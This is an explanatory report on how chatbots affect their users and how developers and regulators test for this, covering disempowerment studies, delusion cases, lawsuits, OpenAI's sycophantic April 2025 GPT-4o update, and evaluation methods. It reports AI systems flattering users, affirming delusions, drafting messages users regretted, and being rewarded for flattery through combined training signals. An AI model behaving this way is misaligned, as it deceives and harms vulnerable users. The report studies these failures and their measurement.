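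The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One common complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably minimums, because people who regret something may never return to the chat to say so.

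### Users' ratings of these conversations

Users can give Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions and found that, for all three types of disempowerment, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The ratings were also above average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The low ratings are unsurprising, since the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases. But the high ratings for false beliefs show a weakness in relying on user feedback. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory will probably think the chatbot was helpful, and may never find out that it wasn't.

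Training a model directly on such ratings might reward the behaviour. To test this, the researchers had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering ones. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

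Like OpenAI's estimates, this analysis can't establish that the chatbot caused harm. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell what a user had believed before it or did afterward. They also couldn't see how the same person would have rated or acted on a less agreeable reply.

### What clinicians have recorded

Two studies of hospital records suggest that psychiatrists seldom write about chatbot-related harm. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, so they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Such cases were rare overall and most common among people having their first episode of psychosis (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). These patients made up 61% of the cases (Dolan, *"AI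 psychosis" appears rare but real*, 2026).

The other study, by Olsen and colleagues, screened the records of more than 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Neuroscience News. Moore and colleagues write that the study found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, or about one in 1,400. The possible harms included worse delusions, mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

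Both studies probably missed cases, because chatbot use appears in a record only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks, and the clinician then writes it down. They also leave out anyone who never saw a psychiatrist. But a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about a delusion doesn't mean that ChatGPT contributed to it.

Cases in the news give a more alarming picture. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm linked to generative AI. In an article for Stuff (2026), they say that suicide accounted for more than half of the cases whose severity was clear. They stress that this reflects what journalists choose to report, not how often each outcome happens. Someone who believes a strange theory for a month and then recovers is unlikely to make the news.

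*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) described a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts. According to the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the paper draws on existing research, so it has the same limits as the studies it cites and adds no separate evidence that chatbots cause these outcomes. It also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

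### Simulated delusional users

Researchers can't ethically assign someone on the edge of psychosis to a chatbot that may make them worse, so many simulate the user instead. *DelusionEval* (2026) lists several such tests, including one by Paech in which every model reinforced delusions. It criticises the earlier tests for using no data from real users.

Simulations are useful for testing remedies, and the simplest remedy is an instruction to the model. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (November 2026), Luthra told models to "be honest" on the fourth turn of a conversation with a simulated deluded user. The models pushed back, but once the user returned to the delusion, they went back to affirming it within a few turns. The models correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so the reversion was not due to a lack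 of knowledge.

Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement leads it to start agreeing again, but has not tested this. The samples were small, and most of the experiments used a single model. The instruction also came after the model had started to agree, and one given in the first message might work for longer. Developers who try such an instruction should test it over long conversations, because Luthra's would have passed a test that stopped after the first honest reply.

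### The lawsuits

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to the press release that Moore and colleagues cite, the lawsuits allege that ChatGPT emotionally manipulated users, amplified delusions and acted as a "suicide coach". The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI developers, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and Apple, to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". By March 2026, Google also faced a claim that its Gemini chatbot had driven a man to suicide.

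OpenAI described its safeguards in October 2025, shortly before the seven lawsuits. It said its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress, and that it trains them to direct people at risk of suicide to crisis helplines. It also acknowledged that in rare cases a model may not behave as intended.

These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often harm occurs. The cases could still produce valuable evidence if courts order OpenAI to hand over complete conversations or its internal research. Even then, a court would be deciding whether the company is legally responsible, not how much chatbots raise the risk of psychosis across the population.

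### Do chatbots cause delusions, worsen them or reveal them?

The most sceptical explanation is that existing illness is simply showing up in conversations with chatbots. People have long built technology into their delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires. If this were the whole explanation, chatbots would change what people have delusions about, but not how many people become ill or how severely. A hospital could then record more delusions about AI every year while its total number of psychosis cases stayed the same.

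This probably explains some cases, but it doesn't fit the logs well. A television doesn't answer a patient who asks it to confirm that it is sending her secret messages, whereas the chatbots in these logs often agreed and added details, and sometimes explained away objections. *Technological folie à deux* suggests that user and chatbot can reinforce each other's claims in a feedback loop, and that people with existing mental health conditions may be at greater risk. In experiments, chatbots have strengthened or weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and in Chandra and colleagues' simulation even a perfect reasoner could spiral into a false belief.

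Chatbots therefore probably make some people's delusions worse. Moore put it more cautiously, telling Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

Whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well is much less certain. The high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt and a published case report of new psychosis linked to a chatbot are both consistent with a causal effect. But every psychotic illness has a first episode, whether or not the person uses a chatbot. Someone in the early stages may sleep badly and become absorbed in strange ideas, and so spend whole nights talking to ChatGPT. The heavy use would then be an early symptom, even though it came before the diagnosis. People having a first episode may also be younger on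 average than long-term patients and use chatbots more.

Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses, so some of the 19 people may not have had a psychotic illness. A person who becomes convinced, after weeks of praise and false confirmation, that they have founded a new branch of mathematics may have been misled in much the same way as people in experiments on false beliefs, but for longer and with greater harm.

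Better evidence would come from patients who agree to share their complete chat histories and medical records. Researchers could then see whether the sleeplessness and strange beliefs came before or after the heavy chatbot use. Comparing these patients with others who had similar early symptoms but rarely used chatbots would help show whether the chatbot made the illness worse.

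## Testing a model's effects on its users before and after release

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

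The update had gone through OpenAI's usual tests, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

### How the update got through

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

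To illustrate how this can happen with invented scores, suppose an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training favours flattery.

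Before the launch, results generally looked good in both OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process either. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health.

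The test results were good, but the testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test involved real users, but it recorded their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used ChatGPT, none of which would show that someone had made a bad decision. For example, the tenant whose chatbot reassured her about the lawyer's letter would probably have given its answer a thumbs up on Saturday morning.

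By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its procedures:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
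- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even if A/B results looked good.
- Testers' impressions would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes address the failure that OpenAI described. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models' behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had lacked a test of whether the model followed that rule. But the new procedures still mostly assess the model's behaviour, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover what happened to the people who used the update.

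### Scoring outputs

The cheapest way to look for effects on users is to score the model's replies. Testers write a policy, collect difficult conversations and have the model produce the next reply. People or another model then check the reply against the policy.

OpenAI has a test of this kind for emotional reliance, in which a language model grades whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 followed these rules in 97% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. The company chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so 50% was not the old model's failure rate in ordinary use.

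A test like this can find known faults before release and be repeated on every new version. If OpenAI had already built one for sycophancy, it would probably have caught the problem in the April update. But the test measures whether replies follow a policy, and the policy is based on someone's prediction of what will be good for users.

A scoring rule can also reward qualities that don't help the reader. HealthBench, another OpenAI test, scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and long answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a new model and its safety tests.) GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and scored 64.2 before the adjustment:

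64.2 − 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 = 50.9

GPT-5.1 scored highest of the eight models before the deduction and lowest after it. OpenAI has good reasons to penalise padding, but the scores can't show how long an answer should be for a worried person to act on it correctly. Researchers could test this by giving people answers of different lengths and checking their decisions.

### Simulated users

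Some problems appear only after many messages, so developers also have one model play a user and talk to the model being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes the procedure. Policy experts describe the user's character, aims and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages, and a grader checks whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

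Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer simulated conversations, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases (±14 percentage points). The two tests use different material and standards, so the gap doesn't measure how quickly the model's replies get worse as a conversation continues. But a developer who used only the single-message test would have found almost no problems to fix.

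The 60% figure is for the model without a system prompt, which is how other companies can get it when they build their own products. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, claude.ai, the figure rose to 94%. Reviewers had noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as a way to get relief, even while discouraging it, and Anthropic changed the prompt before launch, which partly fixed the problem. People who use the same model through another company's app might not have that protection.

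OpenAI designed its simulated users to be difficult, and their conversations change in response to what the model writes. The table shows the share of messages from each model's reasoning versions that followed OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
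| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest self-harm score of the five. A problem found in an old model may therefore persist through several newer releases.

OpenAI's percentages look higher than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts whole conversations. The difference matters to people who have long conversations, because they need every reply to go well. If each reply had an independent 95.3% chance of following the policy, only 38% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of violations (0.953^20). Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share higher.

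A simulated user has no mood, friendships or decisions that the chatbot could affect. Tests with simulated users can show what the model would write to someone who sounded dependent, but not whether the reply would make a real person more dependent. Simulated patients also predicted poorly which medical scenarios would trouble real users. Anthropic similarly called its test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

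### Human-subject tests before release

A developer can find out how an unreleased model affects people by randomly assigning volunteers to that model, the current one or no chatbot, and measuring them before and after. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used this design. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 also gave people a new model before its full launch, but it measured the wrong things. The mental-health and emotional-reliance scores in the 2026 system cards come from graded conversations, not from measurements of people.

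The number of volunteers depends on the size of the effect that the test needs to detect. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For a small effect, d = 0.2:

2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

The developer therefore needs about 390 people in each group at the end of the study. If 89% finish, as in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, it has to recruit about 440 per group. If only 39% finish, as in Fang and colleagues' trial, it has to recruit about 1,000.

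Rare harms are a different matter. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial of 1,000 people who resemble ChatGPT's users, the expected number showing such signs in a given week is:

1,000 × 0.0007 = 0.7

There is about a 50% chance that nobody in the trial would show them. Even if one person did, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused them.

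The same methods give the numbers needed for other effects, again with 80% power:

| What the trial needs to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| An average effect of d = 0.2 | about 390 |
| An average effect of d = 0.1 | about 1,600 |
| An effect of d = 0.5 on one user in ten and none on the rest | about 6,300 |
| A doubling of a rare sign, from 0.07% to 0.14% of people | about 34,000 |

In the third row, a medium-sized effect on a tenth of users becomes an average effect of only 0.05, so a trial with 390 people per group would almost certainly miss it. Recruiting only heavy users, or people who are already lonely, would make the effect much easier to find. It would also expose more vulnerable people to an untested model, so the researchers would need to exclude those at immediate risk and have clinicians ready to help. But the trial would then leave out the people for whom a bad reply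 is most dangerous.

### Monitoring after release

A developer can observe enough people to study rare events only after release. A classifier, usually another language model, searches real conversations for warning signs, and the developer tracks how often they appear. OpenAI used this kind of monitoring to estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic used similar methods to search for disempowering conversations with Claude.

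Monitoring can find problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI noticed the April 2025 flattery problem by watching early use and reading feedback. But a gradual loss of interest in one's friends is harder to spot than obvious flattery. The company also can't see what happens outside the chat, so it can't tell from its records whether someone stopped using ChatGPT because she felt better or because she was in hospital.

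There is also usually no comparison group. If signs of emotional attachment rise after a new model comes out, the model may have caused the increase, or the launch may have attracted different users.

A gradual release could solve this problem if the company chose at random who received the new model first. With 34,000 people in each group, the company could detect a doubling of a sign that affects 0.07% of users. Groups of that size are far too large for most university trials but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. In practice the groups would need to be larger, because false alarms from the classifier would make the difference harder to detect. A few weeks later, the company could also ask a random sample of each group about their loneliness or recent decisions. It would need their informed consent, since few people expect a software update to be part of an experiment on their mood.

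OpenAI uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. It removes the last reply from real conversations with the old model and has the new model write a new one. OpenAI used this method to predict that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, mental-health replies that break its rules would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. When OpenAI tested the method by using GPT-5.5 to simulate itself, the typical estimate was within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rate.

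The messages in this simulation come from real people, which avoids the main weakness of simulated users. But each conversation ends with the new model's first reply, so the simulation can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have drawn a person into a much longer conversation or persuaded them to call a friend.

### What companies do in late 2026

Developers now test for several of the problems that OpenAI missed in April 2025. That October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra also did better on separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI's models should not engage in romantic role-play with these users or encourage them to treat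 ChatGPT as a substitute for real relationships.

Anthropic publishes results on both sycophancy and mental health. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which Anthropic defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both behaviours is sensible because a developer could otherwise improve a sycophancy score by making the model unpleasant. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental-health results comparable to Claude Opus 5's.

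Anthropic's reviewers also noted that, in conversations about disordered eating, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant. They counted this as an improvement because it might encourage people to seek other support. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it would require asking users whether they sought other support.

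The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI's effects on people directly. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of work by AISI's Human Influence team, which has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. In some of these studies, AI systems were better than human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

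AISI's work shows that a public body can run large human studies, but it does not mean that new models must pass one before release. In the GPT-5.6 card, for instance, the sections on AISI's testing cover alignment, safeguards and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

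That description covers only part of what this field studies. A propaganda campaign clearly fits it. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a lonely person may also distort her beliefs, but this doesn't fit, because nobody planned it and she isn't an important decision-maker. Anthropic's influence-campaign test is similarly narrow, since it measures what someone could do to other people with the model. The code lists studies with human participants as an example of an evaluation method, but developers may use other methods.

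New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human.

California's law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. It adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including reminders to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law requires them to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue.

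These laws mostly regulate what the chatbot displays and what procedures its operator has. California's annual reports will provide useful public data, but a count of referrals is hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are suicidal, because detection has improved or because the chatbot shows a helpline number too readily. Neither law requires operators to find out whether people who saw the helpline number called it.

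Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is still gathering evidence. Its *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) accompanies a discussion paper on how people use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety.

### The case for measuring users

The argument for including user state in safety evaluation is that such evaluation is meant to find serious harm before it reaches many people, and some harms are changes in the user, such as false confidence or a growing need for the chatbot's company. Developers can influence these changes through training. If scoring replies doesn't reliably reveal them, detecting them requires measuring users.

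*Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* both make versions of this argument, and Bean and colleagues apply it to medical chatbots. AISI's team takes a similar view in practice, asking what AI can get people to do as well as the usual question of what AI can do.

OpenAI accepts part of the argument. After the April update, it wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. But its remedy was better tests of the model's behaviour. Whether those tests are enough depends on how well they predict what happens to users, which experiments can measure.

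The evidence that scoring a chatbot's replies doesn't reliably reveal changes in its users is strongest for medical decisions. It is weaker for emotional dependence because few studies have both scored the replies and measured the users in the same trial. Kirk and colleagues came close to doing both, because they controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship. Someone who scored only the model's replies could have correctly predicted the effect on users' attachment but wrongly expected their loneliness to change too.

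### Cost and speed

Testing people takes longer than testing a model, but short experiments are cheap. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, so two groups of 392 would cost £1,764 in payments. Twenty sessions of seven and a half minutes, as in a four-week trial, would take each person two and a half hours. At an assumed £10 an hour, paying 784 people would cost £19,600, plus the cost of staff, questionnaires and replacing people who drop out. By comparison, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips to search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would cost more than $700,000 even at an assumed $1 an hour.

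The speed of releases is a more serious problem. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart, and Anthropic published those for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Developers also update models between major releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it withdrew the last one. A four-week trial of every update would either delay most releases or finish after the next one. *AI Companions* (Linthicum and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford report based on a workshop with researchers and AI companies, also describes the technology as moving faster than the research.

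One solution is to use long trials to find out which quick tests predict a model's effects on users. Doctors can judge a blood-pressure drug by its effect on blood pressure because long studies have already linked blood pressure to heart attacks. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues linked a chatbot's relationship-seeking to users' attachment, then scored 100 other models for relationship-seeking without recruiting anyone. A developer could score a new model in a day. The link would need rechecking from time to time, because the trial used a single Llama model and a newer chatbot might encourage attachment in a way the score doesn't capture.

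Developers could also save the long trials for major changes, such as a new voice or memory feature, and run a short experiment on users' decisions for other releases. This would still miss some harmful updates. Each of the April 2025 changes had looked harmless, and OpenAI concluded from the episode that no launch is small.

### Paternalism and the meaning of a good state

More than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment preferred the sycophantic chatbot. It may seem patronising for a developer to decide that adults who like agreeable chatbots would be better off with a different kind.

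The objection matters more when a developer uses the results to change the product than when it only measures an effect. Measurement takes nothing away from users and gives them information they can't easily get by themselves, because people misled by a chatbot usually don't know it. Changing the product can take away something they value. A person who has nobody else to talk to may reasonably value an AI companion even if a trial finds that it makes the average user slightly more dependent, and a warning or a choice of settings may then be better than removing the feature. The case for changing the model is stronger when users later regret what happened, like the people who told Claude that a message it had drafted "wasn't me".

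It is also hard to agree on what a good result is. Psychiatrists and psychologists whom OpenAI asked to judge replies in serious mental-health situations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, raters who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is well short of a consensus. Judging the effect on a person's life is harder still, because becoming less sure that you were right in a quarrel is good if you were wrong but bad if your partner was mistreating you.

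People disagree about which outcomes are good, which is a good reason not to combine everything into one well-being score. They disagree much less about some outcomes than others. Going to hospital with a brain haemorrhage is better than staying at home, and wanting to stop using a chatbot but being unable to is bad by the user's own standard. A developer could start with outcomes like these and report the more disputed measures separately, so that readers can apply their own values. Developers already have to make such judgements when they write rules for their models. For example, OpenAI's rules require models to support users' real-world relationships, which implies a judgement that those relationships are worth protecting.

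### Leaving harm to product law

Another view is that courts should deal with these harms, as they do when a car or medicine injures someone. Courts look at what happened to a particular person, so nobody has to define a good mental state for hundreds of millions of users. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to be careful without a regulator approving each release.

Lawsuits work best when the harm is severe and its cause is fairly clear. They come too late to protect the person who sues. They are also poorly suited to small harms spread across many people, since someone who is slightly less satisfied with their friendships is unlikely to sue. A family that blames a chatbot for a psychotic episode has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, which is difficult because researchers can't yet tell whether chatbot use contributes to such episodes or only coincides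 with them.

Good tests could help courts by showing how a model tends to affect people and what its developer knew. But developers have a reason not to run them, since an internal study that finds harm could become evidence against the company. Relying on lawsuits alone could therefore leave the public knowing less about these effects. Clear legal protection for companies that test, publish and fix problems would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, as would a rule requiring all developers to test.

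### Small effects

Many of the effects in these experiments are small, and several of the best trials found no average effect on loneliness or emotional health. A sceptic could fairly object that developers would spend months on testing only to confirm that their chatbots have little effect on most people.

A null result is informative if the trial is large enough. Kirk and colleagues reported narrow confidence intervals, which give a developer much better grounds for reassurance than a high score on a policy test. But a model can seriously harm a few people even when its average effect is near zero, so developers should keep monitoring after a null result.

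Small average effects can also matter when a product has very many users. Suppose that 5% of users are above the cut-off for serious depression, and that a chatbot makes everyone's symptoms worse by 0.05 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, about 5.5% would then be above the cut-off, or roughly 5,000 more people for every million users. No individual would notice an effect this small, and a trial would need about 6,300 people per group to detect it.

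The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If a chatbot improved everyone's symptoms by 0.05 standard deviations, nearly 5,000 people per million would drop below the cut-off, and delaying its release would withhold that benefit from them. Developers would therefore need to decide before a trial how large a harm would stop a launch, and count improvements as well. This is because, with enough participants and questionnaires, almost any model would show a statistically significant harm on at least one measure.
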